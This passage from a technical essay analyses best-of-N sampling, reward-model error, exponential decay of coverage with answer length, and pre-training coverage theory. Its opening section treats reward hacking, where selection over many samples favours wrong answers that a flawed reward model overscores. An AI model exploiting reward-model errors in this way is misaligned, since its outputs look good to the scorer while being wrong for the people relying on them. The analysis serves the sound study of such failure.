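So far, more samples have never hurt. That changes when a reward model with errors does the scoring. Suppose the base model gives a correct answer with probability p, and the reward model scores every correct answer 1 and almost every wrong answer 0. But one answer in 10,000 is wrong in a way that earns a score of 1.1. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer only if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no flawed one:

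| N | Correct if p = 0.01 | Correct if p = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 460 | 95% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

With p = 0.01, N can be large enough to find a correct answer and still small enough to avoid the flawed ones. With p = 10^−6, no such N exists. Even with a perfect verifier, 95 per cent success would take three million draws, and a sample of that size contains about 300 flawed answers and three correct ones. Poor coverage forces us to use a large N, which is when the reward model's errors do the most damage. People usually call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

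In their analysis of best-of-N, Huang and colleagues measure the reward model by its mean squared error ε² on draws from the base model. In the example above, ε is only 0.011, because the flawed answers are so rare. An answer can be the output of best-of-N only if it is among the draws, so best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as the base model does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected answer is then at most ε · √N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and writing A for the average ratio of the target, their bound on the shortfall of best-of-N is

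R_max · A/N + ε · √N

The bound requires N to be at least about A. As N grows, the first term falls because the sample gets better, and the second rises because the selection exploits more of the reward model's errors. The two balance when N is about (R_max · A/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall is then about (R_max · A · ε²)^(1/3). With A = 100, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, this gives about 460 draws and a shortfall of 0.22. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N loses about ε · √N, so the loss at large N isn't just a weakness of the proof.

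No method can avoid all of this loss. When A is at least 16, the earlier lower bound of a quarter of ε · √A holds for some combination of true reward, reward model and target, however many samples the method draws. The reward model can be wrong about answers that the base model rarely produces and the target often does, and these errors barely affect ε. In this sense, good coverage is necessary even with unlimited computation. For A = 100 and ε = 0.01, ε · √A is 0.1, so there is a gap between what best-of-N achieves and what might be possible.

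Huang and colleagues close the gap with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims at the distribution that maximizes the estimated reward minus a chi-squared penalty:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, β is the strength of the chi-squared penalty, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws N answers, scores them, and chooses λ so that the average of max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β) over the sample is 1. It then runs rejection sampling with these values as the ratios. If it accepts nothing, it returns one more draw from the base model.

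The ratio in this formula is linear in the score, so it can't go much above R_max/β. This limits the flawed answers' share of the probability, however large N is. In the example with p = 0.01, setting β = 0.005 gives a correct answer 98.8 per cent of the time and takes about 120 draws per accepted answer. With p = 10^−6, no value of β raises the success rate above 1 per cent, because the base model produces flawed answers a hundred times as often as correct ones and the reward model scores them higher.

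Setting β to ε/√A brings the algorithm's shortfall within a constant factor of the lower bound and requires about R_max · √A/ε draws, again ignoring logarithms. For A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,000 draws, roughly twice as many as best-of-N would use. But A and ε are usually unknown, so practitioners have to tune β by trial.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of the MMLU exam questions, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They sampled 20,000 answers per prompt and drew smaller samples from these. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192. The first number in each cell is for best-of-N and the second for InferenceTimePessimism:

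| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tasks, so many of the differences are not statistically significant. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model. There, best-of-N with 8,192 answers did worse than a single draw from the base model. Best-of-N's accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's kept rising. With LLAMA-RM there was practically no difference.

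I would not read the table as a verdict against best-of-N, though.

The experiment used the best β for each task but a fixed N for best-of-N, and N = 8,192 is far above the best value when the reward model is weak. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly beat the chi-squared method in practice, in either quality or number of samples. Theory gives a reason for this on tasks with right and wrong answers, where the average ratio equals the coverage coefficient C. For these tasks, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with about C · log(R_max/ε) samples is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

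For open-ended tasks, Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the selected answer to one drawn from the base model. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure if the reward model rarely misjudges which of two answers is better. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking. They address this with a variant of best-of-N that uses the E_M-divergence to penalize answers the base model is unlikely to produce. The variant's guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

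## When coverage shrinks exponentially with length

The sample sizes so far are for a given coverage coefficient or success probability. How fast they grow with answer length depends on how the target and the base model differ at each step, because the ratios between their probabilities multiply across steps.

### Adding up the steps

By the chain rule of probability, each distribution's probability for a whole answer is a product of H next-step probabilities. The ratio w(y) is therefore a product of H ratios, and its logarithm is a sum over the steps h = 1, …, H:

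log w(y) = Σ log( π*(y_h | y_1, …, y_(h−1)) / π_ref(y_h | y_1, …, y_(h−1)) )

Averaging both sides over answers drawn from the target gives the KL divergence. If the average gap per step is c, the KL divergence is cH. Since log C is never below the KL divergence,

C ≥ exp(cH)

The average ratio obeys the same bound. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the ratio for a whole answer can reach 2^H even when no single step has a ratio above 2. For instance, suppose the base model chooses each bit by coin flip and only one string of H bits is correct. The target gives each correct bit probability 1 and the base model gives it 1/2, so the ratio is 2 at each step and 2^H for the whole string. Even a ratio of 1.01 at every step multiplies to about 21,000 after 1,000 steps.

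A large KL divergence can come from a small part of the target. Suppose the target outputs one fixed string of bits 1 per cent of the time and otherwise flips coins like the base model. For long strings, each added bit then raises the KL divergence by about 0.007 and C grows like 2^H, but Cov_N stays at 0.01. Most of the target becomes exponentially rare only if log w is close to cH for most of the answers the target produces. This happens when the steps contribute independently and no contribution is very large, because log w then typically differs from cH by an amount of order √H, which is small compared with cH for long answers.

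### Strings without a c

In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the base model writes a string of H letters and picks a, b or c with equal probability each time. A string is correct if it contains no c, so

p = (2/3)^H

| Length H | Success probability p | Average draws needed | Time at 1,000 strings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 58 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 3,325 | 3 seconds |
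| 50 | 1.6 × 10^−9 | 640 million | 7 days |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^−18 | 4.1 × 10^17 | 13 million years |

The target is the base model restricted to correct strings, so it picks a and b with probability 1/2 each. The ratio at every step is 1/2 divided by 1/3, or 1.5, so every correct string of 100 letters has w = 1.5^100, about 4.1 × 10^17. The KL divergence, the log of the average ratio and log C therefore all equal 40.5, or 0.405 per letter.

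There is no shortage of correct strings here. At 100 letters there are 2^100 of them, about 10^30, but the base model spreads its probability over 3^100 strings, about 5 × 10^47. Faster hardware barely helps, since a computer ten times as fast can handle strings that are five or six letters longer. A better base model helps far more. If it wrote c only 1 per cent of the time, p would be 0.37 at 100 letters and 0.00004 at 1,000. The decay would still be exponential, but at a fortieth of the rate. (A method that could reject each c as soon as it appeared would need only about 150 letters to write a correct string of 100.)

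### Strings with many ones

The second example, also from Rohatgi and colleagues, uses the fraction of ones in a string of H bits as the reward, rather than pass or fail. The base model sets each bit by coin flip, and β is 1/H, so the target weights each string by exp(number of ones). This weight is a product over the bits, so the target's bits are also independent, and each is a one with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731. The ratio of target to base probability is 1.462 at a one and 0.538 at a zero.

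| Length H | exp(KL) | Average ratio | Coverage coefficient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 45 |
| 100 | 66,000 | 2.5 × 10^8 | 3.1 × 10^16 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10^48 | 1.1 × 10^84 | 9.6 × 10^164 |

At H = 100, the coefficient is almost 500 billion times exp(KL). The string of 100 ones has the maximum ratio, but the target produces it about once in 40 trillion draws. A string with K ones has w = exp(K − 62.0), so a typical string from the target, with 73 ones, has a w of about 59,000. This is close to exp(KL), which is about 66,000 because log w averages 0.111 per bit under the target, or 11.1 in all. Rare strings, here those with around 88 ones, inflate the average ratio, as in the earlier example of 100 independent steps.

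If the goal is to get strings as good as the target's, the relevant figure is exp(KL). Best-of-N with 66,000 draws returns a string with at least 71 ones about two-thirds of the time.

The figure of 66,000 is approximate because log w varies from string to string. Its standard deviation is 0.443 · √H, or 4.4 at H = 100, which makes the sample size uncertain by a factor of about 84 in either direction. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that for independent coin flips in general, the KL divergence grows in proportion to H, while this uncertainty in the exponent grows only in proportion to √H. At H = 10,000, the KL divergence is 1,109 and the standard deviation is 44. The difference between log C and the KL divergence grows in proportion to H, at 0.269 per bit, so the two estimates move further apart as H increases.

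Both still grow exponentially, and the coverage profile shows how abruptly the target becomes unreachable as strings get longer. With N at one million, Cov_N rises from about 0.3 for 100-bit strings to about 0.92 for 200-bit strings.

### What makes the decay exponential

Take a task in which an answer is correct only if every step is right. Let s_h be the probability that the base model gets step h right, given that it got all the earlier steps right. Then

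p = s_1 · s_2 · … · s_H

This is exact, whether or not the steps are independent. If the answer contains d decisions at which s_h is at most 1 − δ, then

p ≤ (1 − δ)^d ≤ exp(−δd)

So p falls exponentially with length if the number of such decisions grows in proportion to length and δ does not shrink. If the decisions are independent, s_h is the base model's chance of getting that decision right. In the task with letters, every letter is a decision and δ is 1/3.

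Counting answers leads to the same conclusion by another route. Suppose the base model gives no single answer a probability above exp(−aH), and there are at most exp(bH) correct answers. Then

p ≤ exp(−(a − b)H)

and coverage is exponentially poor whenever a is greater than b. For the strings without a c, a is log 3 and b is log 2, and their difference is the 0.405 per letter found above. If each prompt has only one correct answer, as in the tasks that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study, b is zero. A model that picks uniformly among k tokens then succeeds with probability 1/k^H.

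With graded rewards, the earlier bound C ≤ exp(R_max/β) means that C can grow exponentially only if R_max/β grows with length. It does in the task with bits, because β is 1/H. Giving one point for each bit equal to 1 and holding β at 1 would define the same target. C may still not grow exponentially when R_max/β grows, because the bound is only an upper limit.

### What prevents it

The bound on C stays fixed if β and the range of rewards do. With the fraction of ones as the reward and β = 0.1, C is 131 at 100 bits and stays below 149 at every length. But the target has only 52.5 per cent ones at 100 bits and 50.25 per cent at 1,000. Coverage stays good only because the target is barely better than the base model, as with the earlier pass-or-fail targets.

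Sampling from the base model is more useful when only a few steps are decisive. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a path-finding task in which the only hard step is choosing the first node. A model that chooses correctly can complete the rest of the path without error. If it guesses the first node from ten candidates, the probability p of producing the correct path is 0.1, regardless of the path's length.

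In real answers, the decisive steps may be a small share of the tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the base model Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. They let the base model write the answers but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the trained model's gain in accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME competition. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35 per cent. An early token can change the rest of the answer. With the insertions, the answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

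That is good evidence that the important differences are sparse, but there can still be many of them. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 per cent is roughly 250 tokens. If the share stays at 4 per cent as answers get longer, the number of important differences grows in proportion to length, and coverage still shrinks exponentially, though at a lower rate.

Some of these 250 tokens may not matter. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses the term "forking tokens" for positions where the model's probabilities are spread over many options, and treats them as branch points in the reasoning. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that fewer than 10 per cent of such tokens are part of planning. At many of the others, only the wording or a calculation varies, so there can be far fewer decisions than uncertain tokens.

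A large set of correct answers also helps, provided that it keeps its share of the base model's probability. We can see the effect by relaxing the rule about the letter c, which makes up a third of the base model's letters on average:

| Letters c allowed | p at H = 100 | p at H = 1,000 | p at H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10^−18 | about 10^−176 | about 10^−1761 |
| Up to 30 per cent | 0.28 | 0.013 | 5 × 10^−13 |
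| Up to 40 per cent | 0.93 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

Longer answers are more likely to succeed if the task allows a higher error rate than the base model's own. If the task requires a lower error rate, the probability of success decays exponentially with length, though possibly too slowly to matter at practical lengths.

Another way to enlarge the set of correct answers is to let later steps repair earlier errors. Suppose a solution that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability 0.1 at each step. If only the final state counts, the chance of success levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91 per cent. Without recovery, it would be 0.004 per cent at 1,000 steps. However, if even a small share of errors is permanent, the chance of success again shrinks exponentially with length. If one error in ten cannot be repaired, it is 37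 per cent at 1,000 steps and about 0.01 per cent at 10,000.

Finally, the steps may succeed or fail together. A base model might pick a sound approach one time in five and then carry it out perfectly, and otherwise get every step wrong. Each step is then right 20 per cent of the time. Multiplying 100 such probabilities gives about 10^−70, but the true p is 0.2 at every length, because s_1 is 0.2 and all the later s_h are 1. In a milder case, errors become rarer as the answer goes on. If the first step is always right and s_h is 1 − 1/h after that, p is exactly 1/H, so it falls only to one in a thousand at 1,000 steps.

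### The constant-error model and its critics

A well-known argument about language models treats every task like the strings without a c. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and no error can be repaired, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this argument in 2023 to claim that models which write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs.

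*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. If each step has error rate e, the chance of success falls to one half after log(1/2)/log(1 − e) steps, which is 69 steps when e is 1 per cent and 693 when e is 0.1 per cent.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate is constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers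 with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and even with an error-free history they did worse than at the start.

If any mistake is fatal, p depends only on the s_h, which are conditional on all earlier steps being correct. Of these two effects, only the decline in accuracy after an error-free history can then make p fall faster than the constant-error model predicts. The tendency of errors to lead to more errors matters when repair is possible, because it makes repair less likely. Models that reason before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

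Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows more directly that the error rate per step depends on the length of the task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, did a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. If the error rate had been constant, about 76 per cent of runs would have got all 48 steps right, but only 72 per cent got even the first 24 right. Further experiments suggested that the largest single cause was the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

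So both experiments suggest that the constant-error model can be too optimistic. Success rates across tasks of different lengths have seemed to show that it can be too pessimistic. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need. If so, the tasks they complete 80 per cent of the time would be about a third as long as those they complete half the time, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that they are a quarter to a sixth as long. By February 2026, Ord had concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate falls during a task. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that a constant rate of decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

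Zhao proves that curves like these cannot show whether the error rate changes during a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step and the other half 2 per cent. The overall success rate is 52 per cent at 100 steps and 18 per cent at 1,000. A single constant error rate fitted at 100 steps would give a success rate of only 0.1 per cent at 1,000, so someone might conclude that errors become rarer during a task, even though success on every task decays exponentially. Zhao shows that the usual curves are even compatible with failure rates that rise as a task goes on. Average success can therefore decline gently even when p is exponentially small on some prompts.

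The broadest attack on the formula comes from Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They divide an answer's n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, whose error rate they expect to approach zero as context accumulates. The chance of a correct answer is then roughly (1 − e_key)^k, where e_key is the error rate on key tokens, so everything depends on how k grows with n. For a 10,000-token answer and an e_key of 5 per cent:

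| Growth of k | Key tokens | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant share of 9 per cent | 900 | 10^−20 |
| Square root of n | 100 | 0.6% |
| Logarithm of n | 9 | 62% |

Arbuzov and colleagues favour the hypothesis that k grows slowly or stops growing, reasoning that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. However, the most direct measurement they cite is that about 9 per cent of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays constant, k grows in proportion to n and coverage shrinks exponentially.

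## What pre-training does to coverage

Pre-training adjusts a model to maximize the probability of each next token in its training text, but the remaining errors add up over an answer. If the KL divergence averages 0.01 per token, it totals 10 over a 1,000-token answer. The earlier estimate of exp(KL/ε) samples is then about 3 × 10^43 for ε = 0.1, which would make sampling long answers impractical. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate can be far too high for models trained on next-token prediction.

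Their target is π_data, the distribution that produced the training text. Good coverage of this text carries over to correct answers if the text contains them often enough. Suppose a tenth of the training answers to each prompt are correct, and take these correct answers as the target. The target then makes no answer more than ten times as likely as π_data does, so

Cov_N (correct answers) ≤ 10 · Cov_(N/10) (training text)

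### Large KL divergence with good coverage

A few prompts missing from the training set can make the KL divergence grow with answer length. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model learns from n prompts, each with an answer of H bits. For nearly all prompts, the bits are fair coin flips. One special prompt, which appears with probability 1/(2n), has bits biased 88 per cent towards either one or zero, and only examples of this prompt reveal which. At least half of all training sets contain no such example. The model must then guess the bias, and whatever it guesses, its KL divergence is large for one of the two possibilities. The paper gives a lower bound of H/(4n). Working through the example gives a slightly smaller constant, about H/(6n), but the divergence still grows in proportion to length.

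With n = 1,000 and H = 100,000, the KL divergence is about 16, and the estimate for ε = 0.1 is about 10^71 samples. But the model is perfect on every prompt except the special one, so Cov_N is at most 0.0005 for every N above 1.

The KL divergence can even be infinite. Suppose there is a single prompt, the answer is 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, and the training set has 500 examples. There is about a 61 per cent chance that the training set contains no 1s. The model that fits the data best then gives 1 a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001. With many thousands of examples, the estimated probability of a 1 would almost certainly be at least half the true probability, and Cov_N would then be zero for N above 2. So an answer that is too rare for the model to learn is also too rare to affect the coverage profile much.

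### The coverage principle

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues extends this to general classes of models. It concerns maximum likelihood, which picks the model in the class that gives the highest total probability to n independent training examples. It assumes that the class contains π_data itself (realisability) and that N is at least 8. For a class of K models, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

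Cov_N ≤ constant · log(K/δ) / n

The length of the answers does not appear. Real model classes are infinite, so the full theorem replaces K with a covering number 𝒩(α). This is the number of distributions needed to have one within α of every model in the class, measured by the log-probability of any answer to any prompt. The bound becomes

Cov_N ≤ constant · ( F / log N + [ log 𝒩(c · log N) + log(1/δ) ] / n )

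where c is a fixed constant and F is the smallest value of log 𝒩(ε)/n + ε over all ε > 0.

The proof compares each model's likelihood with that of π_data. If a model has a Cov_N of 0.01, then on about 1 per cent of the training examples it gives the text at most 1/N of the probability that π_data gives it. Each of these examples lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least log N relative to π_data. The model can be the best fit only if it offsets this loss with gains on the other examples. But π_data generated those examples, so another model's likelihood can rarely exceed that of π_data by much. For any one model, if the loss relative to π_data on each example is capped at log 4, the total gain over π_data exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t/2).

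For instance, a model might give ten training examples 1,000 times less probability than π_data does. Beyond the cap, these examples add 10 · (log 1,000 − log 4), or about 55, to its log loss. The chance that a given model does this and still fits the data at least as well as π_data is at most exp(−27.6), or about one in a trillion. Adding up the chances for K models produces the log K in the bound.

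The bound doesn't depend on sequence length because the proof counts each loss only up to log N. Underestimating an example's probability by a factor of e^H is no worse for Cov_N than underestimating it by a factor of N, while the KL divergence counts the whole loss. Chen and colleagues use the term "coverage principle" for the result that coverage improves faster than cross-entropy with more data. They also show that, for maximum likelihood, neither term of the bound can be removed in general.

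Length can return through the covering number. The paper's running example is a linear model, which computes a score for each token as a weighted sum of fixed features and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. With d weights, Cov_N is at most about d/n, apart from logarithms. With an unlimited number of weights but a limit B on their overall size (for features of size at most 1), the expected Cov_N is at most a constant times

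√( σ² / (n · log N) ) + B²/n

σ² is B² times the variance of the features given the text so far, summed over an answer's tokens and averaged over answers. Tokens that the context determines add nothing, so σ² is a kind of effective length. If a constant share of tokens is uncertain, σ² grows in proportion to H, and in the worst case useful coverage requires at least about H training examples. This requirement on training data is linear in H, unlike the exponential number of samples that sampling-only methods need when coverage is exponentially small.

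### Experiments with paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. The prompt lists a graph's connections, a start and a goal, and the answer is a path. Between them are eight layers of four numbered nodes. Six of the layers have only one node that leads onward, and the other two have two, one even and one odd. Each graph therefore has four valid paths, but the training data use only one. At the two layers with a choice, this path takes the node whose parity matches the layer number in 90 per cent of graphs, and the other node in 10 per cent. The prompt determines which rule applies, through a calculation too hard for the model to learn.

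The model first trained on an equal mixture of these two classes and a third class with random valid paths, then for 50,000 steps on the 90/10 mixture. The KL divergence kept falling throughout the second stage, while coverage improved at first and then got worse.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model knows both rules but cannot tell which one applies. It can choose between them evenly or match their frequencies in the data:

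| Choice of rule | KL | Cov_4 | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 93.8% | 99.98% |
| 90/10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 82% | 93.4% | 97.2% |

Matching the data halves the KL divergence and helps a lot with a single attempt. By twelve attempts it is the worse choice, because it puts too little probability on the less common class.

In the experiment, the KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well across checkpoints (saved versions of the model) when N was small, but the profile predicted it better when N was about a dozen. Chen and colleagues plot pass@4, pass@8 and pass@12, and pass@12 varied only between roughly 96 and 100 per cent. They designed the task to bring out the conflict between loss and coverage, so the experiment shows that lower loss can mean worse coverage but not how often this happens in practice.

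A second experiment used graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and goal. In 94 per cent of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5 per cent, half the layers offered a choice between two nodes, and the data followed a rule too hard to learn from the 512,000 training prompts. The remaining 1 per cent had 16 valid paths, and the data contained one chosen at random. The final KL divergence grew linearly with the number of layers, but Cov_16 was about the same at all three lengths.

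Suppose a model has learned which paths are valid but not the hard rule. On the 5 per cent of graphs that are hard, it finds the right path one time in 16 when the graph has 8 layers and one time in 4,096 when it has 24. Cov_16 is 0.05 in both cases.

### Ways to improve coverage

Maximum likelihood is an idealisation of actual training, which uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD adjusts the weights slightly to make a few training examples more likely. For linear models, Chen and colleagues prove that plain SGD, with one pass over the data and a constant step size, can do worse than maximum likelihood. In their example, Cov_N is still at least about H/(T · log N) after T training answers, even though σ² is at most 1. The step size must be small, of order 1/H, because on some prompts the adjustments grow with the length of the answer. At that step size, the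 model takes about H steps to learn other prompts, which produce only small adjustments.

Gradient normalisation solves this by dividing each adjustment by its own size plus a small constant. The resulting bound on coverage has no H in it. However, each step must average over a batch of examples, and the total number of examples needed for Cov_N = ε grows like 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε². Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, normalises in a similar way. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have the same advantage but have not proved this.

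In test-time training, the model takes a small training step after sampling each token, which makes that token more likely, and resets its weights at the end of the answer. In the example with the biased bits, an answer that begins with mostly ones makes further ones more likely. The model can therefore give long biased answers a reasonable probability without having learned the direction of the bias. For linear models trained one token at a time, test-time training keeps even the KL divergence from growing with H, as long as σ² doesn't grow. The earlier lower bound doesn't apply, because a model whose weights change during generation is no longer in the original class.

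The third remedy is to choose checkpoints by coverage instead of loss. It matters most when no model in the class matches π_data exactly. Chen and colleagues give an example with two candidates, one of which is always within a small factor of π_data and so covers everything. The other is exact on common prompts but gives far too little probability to some answers to a rare prompt. Maximum likelihood picks the second candidate with probability at least 1/4, however large the training set.

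The tournament described earlier, in which each model's coverage is compared with every rival's, comes with a guarantee that does not require realisability. For any a between 0 and 1, the winner satisfies

Cov_(N^(1+a)) (winner) ≤ constant · ( smallest Cov_(N^a) of any candidate + 1/N^(1−a) + log(K/δ)/n )

With N = 10,000 and a = 1/2, the winner's coverage at a factor of one million is about as good as the best candidate's at a factor of 100, up to an additive 0.01 and a term that shrinks with more data. In the first graph experiment, the tournament chose a checkpoint with higher pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

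### Prompts that stay at the level of guessing

These results limit how much of the target is badly covered, but not how bad the coverage of that part can be. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that it can be as bad as random guessing. In their setting, each prompt has one correct answer of H tokens, with k choices for each token. The model is linear, with features of norm at most 1. When the earlier tokens are correct, some weight vector of norm 1 scores the correct next token above every wrong one by a margin of at least γ. A smaller margin makes the task harder to learn.

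They prove that with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, a fraction ε of prompts can have a success probability of at most 1/k^H. This holds for small enough ε and any training method that outputs a linear model of this kind.

The proof uses 1/(2γ²) possible prompts, half of them rare. A coin flip for each prompt decides whether its correct answer is a string of 1s or a string of 2s, so the training examples contain no information about an unseen prompt. The features depend only on the prompt and the latest token, so the model has the same token probabilities at every step. They also put the score of every other token halfway between the scores of 1 and 2. It follows that

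(probability of 1) · (probability of 2) ≤ 1/k²

At least one of the two strings therefore has probability 1/k^H or less, and for an unseen prompt it is the correct one at least half the time. Counting the unseen prompts shows that the share of prompts at this level is, on average, at least

(1/8) · min( 1, 1/(4γ²n) )

With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.03 per cent of prompts. If k = 10 and H = 100, the success probability on those prompts is at most 10^−100.

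The theorem rules out a better training method only for these linear models, because it depends on their limited features. A more flexible model could do much better on the same task. For example, a model that could look back at its first token could pick 1 or 2 at random and then repeat it, and it would be right half the time on unseen prompts.

The theorem is compatible with the coverage principle. When each prompt has one correct answer, the coverage principle limits the share of prompts with a success probability of at most 1/N, and the lower bound concerns how small the probability can be on those prompts. The two results also give roughly the same size for that share. A linear model needs weights of size about 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors, to be nearly certain of every correct token, so the B²/n term in the bound for linear models is about 1/(γ²n), which matches the lower bound. Mousavi-Hosseini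 and Erdogdu also show that gradient descent with a step size adapted to each example reaches an average error of about 1/(γ²n).

Pre-training can therefore leave a model with excellent coverage on most prompts and exponentially small coverage on a few. More data shrinks the poorly covered group but does not necessarily improve coverage on the prompts that remain in it. These prompts may go unnoticed when someone samples from the training distribution and accepts a small failure rate, but they may make up most of a set of problems chosen because models keep failing on them.

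### Assumptions behind both results

Both analyses assume that some model in the class fits the data, although the tournament and some other results relax this. Chen and colleagues' general theorem does not require linear models, but their guarantees for gradient descent do, as does all of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theory. These linear models have fixed features, whereas a real network learns its features during training. The general theorem also uses covering numbers, which tend to overstate how much data large networks need, so it explains why coverage can be good but does not predict its value for a particular model.

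Both analyses also draw test prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts and require training data that contain good answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that every training example comes with the correct answer. Chen and colleagues require only that correct answers appear reasonably often in the training text. If one training answer in ten is correct, the uncovered share of the target is at most ten times the uncovered share of the training text. If one in a trillion is correct, the bound is a trillion times that share, so even near-perfect coverage of the training text does not guarantee any coverage of correct answers.

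## Why sampling alone cannot find a rare answer

On prompts where a pre-trained model does little better than random guessing, best-of-N and rejection sampling take about 1/p draws to find a correct answer, where p is the probability that a single draw is correct. Choosing which answers to try, or computing for a long time between tries, doesn't help much if the correct answer could be anywhere and a try reveals only whether that one answer is correct.

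### The hidden-answer proof

Suppose there are M possible answers, and the base model produces each with probability 1/M. One of them, picked uniformly at random, has reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. Then p is 1/M and the coverage coefficient C is M. The method may submit any answer for scoring, even one the base model didn't produce, and may use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

Consider a method that makes no random choices. Its first try, y_1, is the same wherever the correct answer is. If y_1 scores 0, the second try, y_2, is also the same for every remaining position, because a single zero is all the method has to go on. Continuing in this way gives a fixed list y_1, …, y_Q of the answers that the method tries for as long as every score is 0. It succeeds within Q tries only if the correct answer is on this list. The list contains at most Q of the M equally likely answers,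 so

P(success within Q tries) ≤ Q/M

A method that makes random choices could make them all before it starts and then follow fixed rules. The bound holds for every outcome of those choices, so it also holds on average over them. If the method may return an untested answer at the end, it has one extra guess, and the bound becomes (Q + 1)/M.

An even chance of success therefore takes about M/2 tries or more. The bound is an average over the possible positions of the correct answer, so for every method there is at least one position where the chance is no better than Q/M. (Computer scientists call this step from an average to a worst case Yao's principle.)

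Independent draws come close to this limit. They sometimes repeat an answer, so they need about 0.69M tries for a 50 per cent chance of finding the right one and 3M for a 95 per cent chance. A search that never repeats an answer needs 0.5M and 0.95M tries.

The same proof works when there are many correct answers, as long as each particular answer has a chance of at most p of being correct when we draw the problem at random. The chance that at least one of the Q answers on the list is correct is then at most Qp. For example, suppose that an answer is a string of 100 letters, each a, b or c, and that each position has its own forbidden letter, chosen at random and kept secret. There are 2^100 correct strings, but any particular string is correct with probability (2/3)^100, so an even chance of finding a correct one takes at least 2 × 10^17 tries. In the earlier version of this task the forbidden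 letter was always c, so anyone who knew that rule could write 100 a's and succeed on the first try.

Each try in the proof tests one answer, but a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm can find the correct answer with about 0.8 · √M evaluations of the reward. For 100-bit strings, that is still about 9 × 10^14 evaluations.

### The premises and where they fail

The argument that poor coverage defeats sampling has four premises:

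1. The method reaches good answers only through samples from the base model.
2. Only complete answers receive scores.
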